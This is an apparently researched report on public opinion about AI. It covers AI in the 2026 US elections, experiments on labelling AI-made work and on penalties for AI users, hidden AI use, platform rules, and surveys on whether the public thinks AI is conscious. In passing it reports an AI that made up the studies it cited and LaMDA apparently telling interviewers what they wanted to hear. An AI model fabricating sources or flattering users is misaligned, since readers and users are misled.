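Newsweek's count would suggest that boosters did worse if 60% of House Republicans were boosters, but it would be roughly as expected if 85% were.

Such a count can be misleading, as Trump's 2025 tax law shows. Twelve of the 13 defeated boosters had voted for the law, so by the same reasoning, taxes would have caused their defeat. But only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, and one of them, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, was among the 15 who lost, so voting for the law was, if anything, slightly less common among the losers than in the party as a whole.

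Researchers would have to compare boosters and sceptics in similar districts, not just losers with winners, because Republicans in closely divided districts were more likely to lose whatever they thought about AI. Newsweek's Senate figures are even less useful. It reports that two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, but gives this as 60% instead of 40%. It seems to have counted Graham as a third because she received AI money.

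Other evidence suggests that AI was not a major reason for the Republicans' losses. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that a *New York Times*/Siena poll in September found slightly more voters trusting Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. AI was the only subject in the poll with an encouraging result for Republicans. An earlier survey by Navigator Research found that 25% trusted Republicans more on AI and 23% trusted Democrats more, and few people ranked AI among the most important issues. Americans also had more familiar reasons to vote against the president's party. Oliphant (2026), in *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative*, describes widespread concern in July about the cost of health care, housing, food and energy.

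The super PACs' results support the same conclusion. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites, even though the two networks took opposite sides on AI regulation.

Still, data centres may have cost Republicans some votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. One exception was when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who might be persuaded by hearing about it. Support for data centres was unpopular enough to count as such a position. A shift of half a percentage point can also decide a very close race, so AI quite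 possibly changed the result somewhere, though nobody has shown where.

Researchers could test whether data centres moved votes by checking whether precincts near a proposed site swung further to the Democrats than similar precincts elsewhere in the same district. In South Carolina, they could also compare Graham's share of the vote with those of other Republicans running statewide on the same day. If she did much worse, the attacks on her may have mattered, although she may have had other weaknesses.

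Candidates in 2028 will treat AI according to what they believe happened in 2026. If party strategists accept Newsweek's count, they will tell candidates to attack data centres, whether or not those attacks win votes. Stan quotes Public First as calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Public First wants regulation, so it gains if legislators believe that opposing regulation is dangerous.

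### Moratoriums and a new name for AI

Some governments responded to the public mood before the election. In July 2026 New York imposed a moratorium on data centres. A temporary halt like this can give officials time to measure water use, study electricity prices and write rules. It also lets politicians show angry voters that they have acted before deciding which complaints are right.

A state moratorium on data centers may not limit electricity bills as much as its supporters expect. Ohio, for example, shares the PJM grid with Virginia. If Ohio stops new construction and companies build in Virginia instead, the extra demand can still raise what Ohio households pay to keep power plants available. The new governor could keep his promise in full and voters' bills could still rise. A moratorium would do more for people who object to noise, local water use or the loss of farmland.

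Trump took the opposite side. He called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News, and wrote in August that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". On September 29, the day six companies signed his voluntary safety Accord, he also issued an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the order didn't change AI's legal definition, so the new name applies to the same systems.

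Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had already popularized the word for an intellect that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Under the order, it also covers a program that sorts tax forms. A reader who knows only the older meaning might think the tax office has a machine smarter than any human. If a researcher warns about superintelligence, people who know only the official meaning might assume he is worried about software for sorting forms. The ambiguity could therefore make people trust some claims too much and others too little, as LaCroix and colleagues argue about the industry's own vocabulary.

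Nobody seems to have tested how the public responds to the new name, "Super Intelligence". Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human-like words barely changed people's opinions after one reading, which suggests that one press release will do little. Years of official documents using the name might do more. Pollsters could test this cheaply by asking half of a random sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "Super Intelligence". They would have to keep the old wording in their yearly questions, or an effect of the new wording could be mistaken for a shift in opinion over time.

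### A campaign in South Korea

South Korean politicians had different incentives. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, while the United States and Italy had the highest levels of concern, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. In that year's presidential election, the two leading candidates competed to support AI. Lee Jae-myung, who won, promised 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of public and private investment in AI, and his conservative rival, Kim Moon-soo, promised a fund of the same size. A candidate who ran against data centres would have had far fewer worried voters to appeal to than one in the United States.

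Party loyalty affects trust in AI regulation outside America too. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in many countries people's trust in their own government to regulate AI was related to the party they preferred or to whether they supported the governing coalition. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI well. Both the South Korean candidates and the American politicians chose claims that suited what their voters already believed, and the South Koreans' promises weren't necessarily better supported by evidence than the American attacks on data centres.

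## How AI-made work and its users are treated

Most people decide every day whether to believe an article, play a song or rely on a colleague's report. Once they learn that AI helped make the work, their opinion of AI may affect how they treat it and the person who made it. Researchers measure this by showing different people identical work and telling only some of them that AI was involved.

### Labels on articles and messages

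*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment with 3,861 British adults from a randomly recruited panel. Participants saw a news article about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, on a page that looked like the BBC's website. For a random half, the page ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. People who saw this label rated the article's accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy. The label had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on worry about online misinformation.

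The researchers also gave a random half of the sample a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. The explanation made the label less damaging, although they had expected the opposite. Their figures imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and by 0.08 among those who had. More than half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the label's effect was probably a reaction to something unfamiliar.

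Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no source. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this shift or to accuracy ratings. Labels therefore look like weak protection against propaganda, although the word "expert" may have reassured people who would have doubted a plain "AI-generated" label.

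In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had 180 Americans rate an article about disaster relief that a language model had rewritten. They then told the readers about the rewriting, showed them the original and asked again. Trust fell by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. The abstract says that disclosure "modestly improved trustworthiness", which contradicts the results section. The fall is weak evidence that disclosure lowers trust, because readers may have been reacting to the original article and no group answered twice without being told about the rewriting. The researchers also discarded 115 of 225 sets of written comments, some because participants had apparently pasted in a chatbot's answers.

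*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviews 47 studies of how audiences react to AI in journalism. Most comparisons found no difference between news credited to AI and news credited to people. Readers were more likely to be sceptical when a label implied that a machine had done everything and mentioned no human check.

Labels may matter more when readers suspect that some of what they see is AI-made. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when people believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Online bookshops also sell such a mixture, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out, so Amazon reviewers can suspect any book.

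In *Know Your Author* (2026), an AI label on two short stories made no reliable difference to their average ratings, though readers assumed that writing them had taken far less time. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the labelled stories.

### How people judge those who use AI

The penalty is clearer when people judge a person instead of a text. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in each one people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of some of these drops. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying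 that AI had only done the proofreading, didn't remove the penalty.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that employees who used AI also seemed less competent and less motivated, and that employees expected this. The penalty isn't just for needing help, because AI users were also rated lower than employees who got help from other sources, as the same researchers describe in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024). In a hiring task, people who didn't use AI hired AI users less often.

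The penalty for using AI is larger for some people than for others. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical computer code. Those told that the programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9% lower, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. Fortune (2026) reports a study of identical CVs written with AI, one under the name Emily and the other James. Emily's CV was twice as likely to raise doubts about competence, while one reviewer excused James by saying he "just needed a bit of help".

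Some people will even pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) offered workers a £1 bonus for counting emojis in five pictures, and let them get a language model's answers by clicking a button. They then gave 491 British adults 40p each to keep or spend on destroying workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p. In one version, the adults saw how often the worker had actually used the model, and in the other they saw only what the worker had reported. The table shows the average share of the bonus that the adults destroyed.

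| Pictures on which the worker used AI | Destroyed when use was visible | Destroyed when the worker reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 14% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 4 | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 36% | 32% |

People destroyed about 10% even when the worker had no access to AI, so the extra punishment for relying on it completely was about 26 percentage points. When the worker relied on AI completely, half of the participants destroyed 20% or less, and a minority destroyed much more. The task was counting emojis, where effort is the whole point, so people may be more lenient when someone uses AI to draft a contract.

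In most of these experiments the work was identical, so the penalty can't reflect worse work. But the judges may have been applying a rule of thumb that works well in real offices, where AI use sometimes means that nobody checked the result. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, nearly a fifth, described having to verify claims or redo work because colleagues had passed on unreviewed AI output. One complained that a "please verify" note on such a document amounted to "subcontracting the work to ME!" Someone who likes AI would object to this extra work too.

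### Whether the penalty fades as more people use AI

The penalty for using AI might fade as more people adopt it. The best evidence is a study of code review at a large Chinese technology company. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, which is apparently the same experiment as Acar's. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated AI users' competence 0.46 standard deviations lower, a moderate effect, while reviewers who had adopted it showed almost no penalty (0.02). Only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. If 90% had, and the new adopters judged like the existing ones, the average penalty would be about 0.06 (0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9 × 0.02).

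In late 2025, Butler and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, to review four pieces of code each. Each piece carried a randomly assigned note saying whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. Saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the ratings. The engineers did rate identical code higher when the note said a senior engineer had written it, so the experiment could detect bias.

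The result rules out a penalty as large as the Chinese one, but the study could have missed a smaller one. Some engineers may also have missed the AI note, since it was part of a short message beside the code. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its staff are unusually likely to think using them is normal. Most of the researchers also work at Microsoft.

Other experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In the emoji experiment, regular users of language models increased their punishment less as the worker's AI use rose. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who favour technology. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of reactions to colleagues who work with AI, argues that knowing someone uses AI will reveal less about them as the tools become standard.

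None of these researchers followed the same people over time. Early adopters may never have minded AI use. If so, late adopters could still object to it after they start using AI. American opinion of AI has worsened since 2024 while use has grown, so wider use doesn't automatically bring acceptance. A company could test whether using AI changes people's judgments by giving AI tools to a random half of its staff for six months and then asking everyone to review labelled work.

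### Why people hide their use of AI

In the emoji experiment, workers who used AI on all five pictures and admitted it lost 32% of the £1 bonus on average, while those who reported no use lost only 12%. Lying would therefore have saved a heavy user about 20p, even though people were slightly suspicious of such denials. Because of that suspicion, workers who truthfully reported no use lost a little more than those whose non-use was visible.

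Outside the laboratory, people who hide their AI use risk discovery, and Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by somebody else reduces trust more than admitting it. Hiding it can still preserve more trust if discovery is unlikely enough. For example, if a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by admitting AI use and 30% if the client found out, she would lose less trust on average by hiding it as long as the chance of discovery was below two in three. The chance is probably far lower for a well-edited text.

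Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) feared that others would think they had done no work, and one would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Many preferred to explain what they had used AI for, because with a label alone they got no credit for their own part. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers have a particular reason to conceal AI use, because their next job depends on clients' public reviews.

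Others respond by using AI less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that workers relied less on AI's help when the person evaluating them could see how much they used it. Their fear of being judged for it was justified, since evaluators sometimes ranked a worker who had relied less on AI above one who had relied more, despite the first being 10 percentage points less accurate.

### What hidden use does to AI's reputation

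People who hide good AI work remove it from the evidence that others use to judge AI. Suppose an office's staff write 100 reports with AI and 100 without, and 80 in each group are good. Colleagues recognise AI in half of the bad AI reports, because of invented references or empty phrases, but in only 5% of the good ones. They therefore know of 14 AI reports, 10 bad and 4 good, and conclude that 29% of AI reports are good. The other 186 reports all pass as human work, and 156 of them are good, so 84% of human reports seem to be good, although the true rate for both groups is 80%.

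The colleagues' view is understandable, since every report they recognized as AI's work really was, but they wrongly treat those reports as typical. Better AI wouldn't fully correct this mistake. If 95 of the 100 AI reports were good, colleagues would notice only about seven, and about a third of those would be bad. The word "slop" probably makes this worse, because it gives people a name for bad AI work and there is no common name for the good work they missed.

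Some evidence supports parts of this reasoning. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no source for their AI-written messages, 39% of readers thought a human had written them and 31% thought AI had. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an older experiment in which readers found computer-written news more credible than human-written news when they didn't know the source, but preferred articles labeled as human-written. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), participants graded two short arguments without being told that AI had written one. About nine in ten identified the AI text anyway, and their grades tended to follow their opinion of AI's reasoning.

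But participants in that experiment who preferred the AI text made the opposite mistake, praising its use of research although the AI had made up the studies it cited. Companies also publicise their best results, so someone who learns about AI mainly from announcements will see a higher share of successes than is typical. Hidden use would affect the opinions of people who judge AI mostly by the cases they catch. Hidden use may also help to explain why Americans said AI was worse than people at every task Gallup listed, though nobody seems to have measured how much it contributes.

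### Rules on AI-made work

Platforms and employers can also distort the evidence by deciding which AI-made work people see. The streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the company says it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, people typically use software to play their own tracks repeatedly and collect royalties.

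Streaming fraud is a measured harm, and it can take royalties from musicians whom people actually listen to. The most direct response is to withhold payment for fake streams, whoever or whatever made the music. Keeping every AI track out of recommendations also affects someone who made a song honestly at home. Deezer could answer that mass AI uploads are a reasonable warning sign, because a fraudster with thousands of cheap tracks can spread fake plays so thinly that no single track looks suspicious. But the exclusion also means that listeners come across few AI songs they might have liked. AI music's tiny share of streams then looks like proof that nobody wants it, when that share is partly a result of the rule.

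A rule adopted because of a measured harm should change when the measurements do. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its moderators explained that the answers were too often wrong, looked plausible and took almost no effort to post, so volunteers couldn't keep up. That was a good reason in 2022, but error rates from that year don't show how often today's models are wrong. The volume of posts could still justify limits even if most of the answers were now right.

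Other rules mainly serve a preference. In January 2026 the online music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or largely by AI, saying that it wanted fans to be confident that humans had made the music they found there. A shop is entitled to do this, as a restaurant is entitled to serve only vegetarian food. The rule gives customers what they want, but it is not evidence that AI music is bad or harmful, since it would make just as much sense if AI songs were excellent.

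According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), many journals forbid the experts who review papers to use AI. Reviewers who use it anyway can't say so without admitting a violation, and there is no way for the others to prove they didn't. As a result, the journals don't learn whether AI makes reviews better or worse.

### The case for labels

The simplest argument for labels is that people have a right to know what they are reading, hearing or buying, even if knowing lowers their opinion of it. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, 97% couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music, and 80% wanted clear labels. Someone who would feel cheated to learn that a chatbot had written a friend's letter of condolence cares who wrote it, however good the letter is, and she can't act on that without being told.

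*From AI labels to trust* reports an experiment in which labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic, and argues that transparency may rightly reduce confidence. If AI-written articles contain more errors than others, a label that makes readers trust them a little less helps readers judge them more accurately. Otherwise, the label makes readers underrate them. Error rates vary between models and publishers, so a label that says only "AI" can't tell readers whether they should trust a particular article less.

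Labels could also correct the bias that hidden use creates. If the staff in the office example had labelled all 100 AI reports, their colleagues would have seen that 80 of them were good. But each person who labels good work bears the penalty alone, while everyone benefits from the better evidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* concludes that voluntary disclosure won't produce a workable standard in science. When honest users lose by disclosing, they stop doing it, and readers then learn little from the absence of a label.

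Compulsory disclosure has to be enforceable. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, suggest that the threat of exposure, for example by AI detectors, can make people comply. But detectors can be badly wrong, as the FTC's case against Workado showed, and an honest writer who was falsely accused would lose a great deal of trust. Labelling some items can also make people believe the unlabelled ones more, so a rule that only honest people follow would help those who break it.

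A more detailed statement would avoid some of these problems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* recommends that researchers report the stages of their work at which they used AI, so that readers can distinguish someone who used it to check grammar from someone who used it to generate results. It compares this to preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data. Scientists first resented preregistration as a sign of distrust, but over about a decade it became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required and displayed it.

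The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A label should therefore mean that nobody checked the article properly, which makes it a more useful warning than a label on all AI-generated text. But the exemption lets publishers leave their best AI-written articles unlabelled, so readers will keep assuming that people wrote them.

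## Whether the public sees AI systems as minds

A few engineers and executives have suggested that an AI system might be conscious, and others say that none is. Scientists disagree about what consciousness is and how to detect it, so no audit or benchmark can settle the question. The public's beliefs still matter because they can affect how people treat chatbots and which laws they want.

Consciousness usually means having any experience at all, and sentience means having experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used "subjective experience" to cover both in a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers.

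### How many people think AI is conscious

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has repeated its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. That year, 18.1% of American respondents thought sentient AI already existed. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 18.8% thought so in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure.

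Other questions produce very different numbers. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, the median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?* announced, based on a survey of 300 Americans, that two-thirds of people thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness.

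All three results could describe the same opinions. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in the AIMS survey, but might choose a rating just above the lowest in the Waterloo survey, which would put them among the two-thirds. In the Dreksler survey, at least half of the public gave a figure of 5% or more and at least a quarter gave 0%, so between half and three-quarters saw some chance. The Waterloo press office exaggerated public belief by using the headline "Most people say yes" and quoting the psychologist Clara Colombatto as saying that AI consciousness was "already a reality" for most of the public.

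In a study by Ali Ladak and colleagues, 975 people rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things. On average, they rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) lists the study among the Sentience Institute's projects.

The AIMS respondents came from opt-in panels, so careless answers may have inflated the 17%. Pauketat and colleagues also put the 2024 questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only 11% thought sentient AI existed. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI, and differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI explained little of that gap. Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample on Prolific, so their figures may be too low.

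*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes public opinion as moving in a direction that could change society, whether or not AI is conscious. The share of AIMS respondents who think sentient AI exists did not rise up to 2024. However, Pauketat reports that people attributed more mental abilities to AI in 2023 than in 2021 and felt more moral concern for it. The institute repeated the survey in 2025, but its January 2026 summary gave no figures from it. The public's median estimate of the chance that conscious AI will exist was 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, close to the researchers' 25% and 70%.

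### Why a chatbot can seem conscious

People see minds in things that have none. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers described moving triangles and circles as characters who chased and fled from one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses an evolutionary explanation, that mistaking the wind in a bush for a predator is much safer than overlooking a real one. Conversation strengthens the impression of a mind, because until recently only people could talk sensibly about almost anything. Even in the 1960s, some users thought that ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their statements into questions, understood them.

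Psychologists distinguish agency, which includes planning and acting, from experience, which includes feeling. A user can think that a chatbot plans without thinking that it feels anything. But many people believe that some tasks require feeling. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI system could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience.

| Task | Public | AI researchers |
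| --- | --- | --- |
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Work as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Hold a convincing online chat | 31% | 21% |

Someone who holds such a view and then finds an AI therapist as good as a human one could conclude that the AI is conscious, or that therapists don't need to be. Nobody seems to have followed people over time to see which conclusion they draw. If many decide that the AI is conscious, belief in conscious AI will rise as the systems improve, whatever companies and newspapers say.

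Personal use may matter too. The University of Waterloo reports that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious, but people who already saw a mind in it may have enjoyed using it more. The two AIMS samples show the opposite pattern. Prolific users were more likely than the main sample to have talked with a robot or AI (64% versus 29%), but less likely to think sentient AI existed. Neither comparison shows how using a chatbot affects a person's beliefs.

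Some users feel that a chatbot cares about them. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, a group that makes up 27% of adult internet users. Of these, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being and 43% that it understands them as a person. The 36% amount to about one in ten adult internet users. The question didn't mention consciousness, so these respondents may mean only that the replies are kind and relevant.

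Seeing feelings in a chatbot doesn't seem to make people trust it more. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming studied 410 people. Those who thought a chatbot was more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who thought it had more feelings followed it somewhat less, though these are only correlations.

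There is little evidence that films influence whether people see AI systems as minds, although they are a popular explanation. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who read or watched more about AI felt more moral concern for it. Their question combined films with news, product descriptions and journal papers, so it can't isolate the effect of films. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the kind of AI that first came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. People who think of chatbots first may still use ideas from films to interpret them.

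### The Google engineer who said a chatbot was sentient

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had published a transcript, edited together from several conversations, in which LaMDA's replies described it as a person. In one question, he assumed that LaMDA would want more people at Google to know it was sentient, and the chatbot's reply was yes. When the *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, the answer was no. Lemoine told her that it had given her the answer she wanted, which could equally explain the answers he got.

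Google said its experts had reviewed engineer Blake Lemoine's evidence that its language model LaMDA was sentient and found that it didn't support his claim. In July 2022 it dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. The public couldn't use LaMDA at the time, so readers had to decide whether to believe the engineer or his employer.

The AIMS surveys show no lasting rise in the belief that sentient AI exists. The share who held it was 18.1% the year before the story and 18.8% the year after. Each survey included more than 1,000 people, so a rise of four points or more would probably have been visible. But this is a weak test of the story's effect, because nobody appears to have surveyed the same people just before and just after it, and ChatGPT came out between the two AIMS surveys. The coverage also included strong rebuttals. Dreksler and colleagues cite some articles that called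 Lemoine's claim premature and others that called it a distraction from more pressing risks.

### Companies that disagree about model welfare

Anthropic hired a researcher to work on AI welfare in 2024 and announced a research programme on it in April 2025. It argued that its models could now communicate, plan and pursue goals, and that scientists had no consensus on whether such systems could be conscious. In August 2025 it let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models had welfare.

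The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" (quoted by Dreksler and colleagues). He saw no evidence that today's AI systems were conscious, but he worried that companies could soon build systems that merely seemed conscious by combining fluent language, long memory and claims about feelings. He feared that people would become attached to these systems, lose touch with reality, and campaign for AI rights and citizenship, so he wanted companies to avoid designs that suggest an inner life.

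Both companies have an interest in their positions. A suggestion that Claude may be conscious can act as advertising, as a warning of danger can. The suggestion is also awkward for a company selling the product, because a conscious system might be owed something. Microsoft sells AI to businesses as a tool, and it would face new duties and costs if customers or legislators decided that the tool could suffer. But it also profits when people enjoy talking to its products. In October 2025 it gave its Copilot assistant an animated face called Mico. Suleyman had earlier co-founded a company whose chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a kind companion.

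The companies disagree mainly about which mistake is worse. If people wrongly deny that AI systems can feel, companies might cause suffering on a huge scale without anyone objecting. The opposite mistake may lead people to give time, money and legal protection to machines that can't benefit.

News reports can make a cautious statement sound bolder. In a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the company didn't know whether its models were conscious but was open to the idea. The New York Sun's headline, *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust*, left out the "don't know".

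Companies also train chatbots in ways that influence what they say about consciousness, which may affect public opinion more than any press release. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 48% of the public and 34% of AI researchers said an AI system's own opinion would be very or extremely important in deciding whether it had subjective experience. But a company could train a model to claim feelings or to deny them, so either answer is poor evidence. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, its models should treat the question of whether they are conscious as unresolved.

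### Experiments on belief in AI minds

Some experiments show that the way an AI system is described can change how people see it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives, and then let them talk to it. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy and empathetic. Most of the people who were told it was caring believed this, but fewer than half of those who were told it was manipulative did.

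The Sentience Institute's researchers asked 2,702 people to read about imaginary AI systems. Readers attributed more mental abilities and gave more moral consideration to systems described as sentient than to those described as autonomous, which they found more threatening. Accepting a description in a story is much easier than believing a company's statement about a real product. The experiment in which human-like wording barely changed readers' opinions dealt with matters such as responsibility and control.

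No published experiment seems to have tested whether Anthropic's statements, Suleyman's warning or news coverage like that of Lemoine changes belief in conscious AI. Pauketat lists the effects of stories about AI among the institute's current projects but gives no results. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Anthropic's statements, Suleyman's warning or neither, then ask everyone how likely it is that a named chatbot is conscious. They would need to ask again a few weeks later, because a warning that people will mistake AI for a mind might itself spread the idea that it is one.

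### What people would owe a conscious machine

Dreksler and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were confident an AI system had subjective experience. The table shows the share who agreed that such a system should have each right or duty.

| The system should | Public | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a responsibility to treat others well | 85% | 81% |
| Answer for its actions | 77% | 74% |
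| Get the kind of care people give pets | 55% | 48% |
| Get the same respect as people | 49% | 43% |
| Have "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Be free to act without others' control | 33% | 29% |

Both groups were more willing to assign duties to a conscious machine than to give it rights. Just under half of the public supported legal protection for it, while 28% were opposed. Anthis and colleagues found that 71% agreed in 2023 with the vaguer idea that sentient AI deserves respect, while 38% supported legal rights for it.

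The public is far less concerned for the welfare of AI than for that of animals. In the Dreksler survey, 91% thought society should protect animals' welfare for their own sake, compared with 43% for AI with subjective experience and 49% for businesses. Another finding was that 22% would protect AI without subjective experience, although it would have no feelings.

These answers are about a hypothetical machine. The median respondent from the public would need to be 67% confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the median estimate of the chance that such a system existed was 5%. So most people probably don't think they owe today's chatbots anything, even if they would protect a machine that could suffer.

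Support for caution is also hard to interpret. In the same survey, 85% of the public wanted developers to introduce safeguards now against the risks of conscious AI, but it was unclear from the question whether the safeguards were meant to protect people or the machines. Fear of AI may be a stronger reason than concern for it, since 59% thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity and only 14% disagreed.

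In the AIMS survey, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, excluding people with no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a government ban, with 31% of the public in favour and 41% against. Differences between Prolific's users and other respondents explain part of the gap, but 57% of Prolific users supported a ban in the AIMS survey, so most of the gap probably comes from the question wording and answer options.

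### Insults and abuse

In the summer of 2025, "clanker", a *Star Wars* insult for robots, became a popular word for AI online. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, used it to promote a bill that would let callers to customer service lines ask for a human. Some people made comic videos in which humans refuse to serve clankers or let them into the family. Several of these copied old racist jokes, with robots in place of Black people, and viewers complained that the clanker joke had become a way to repeat the racist ones.

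Insulting a machine doesn't show that the speaker thinks it has a mind, since people also swear at printers. But people can also see a mind in a machine and still mistreat it. For *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had kicked, hit or obstructed a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Most saw the robot as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

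In the 2024 AIMS survey, 4% of Americans had directly witnessed someone abusing a robot, and 13% had seen it in a video or other images. Nobody appears to have asked the same people both whether they insult AI and whether they would protect a conscious one. A person could easily do both, because they would be insulting existing chatbots, which most people don't think can feel, and protecting a machine that could.

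### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they have feelings, so a legislature could grant or refuse legal personhood to AI without deciding whether AI is conscious.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny personhood to AI. All three laws also cover animals and parts of nature. Utah passed its law after a campaign to win legal rights for the Great Salt Lake, so AI was not its main target.

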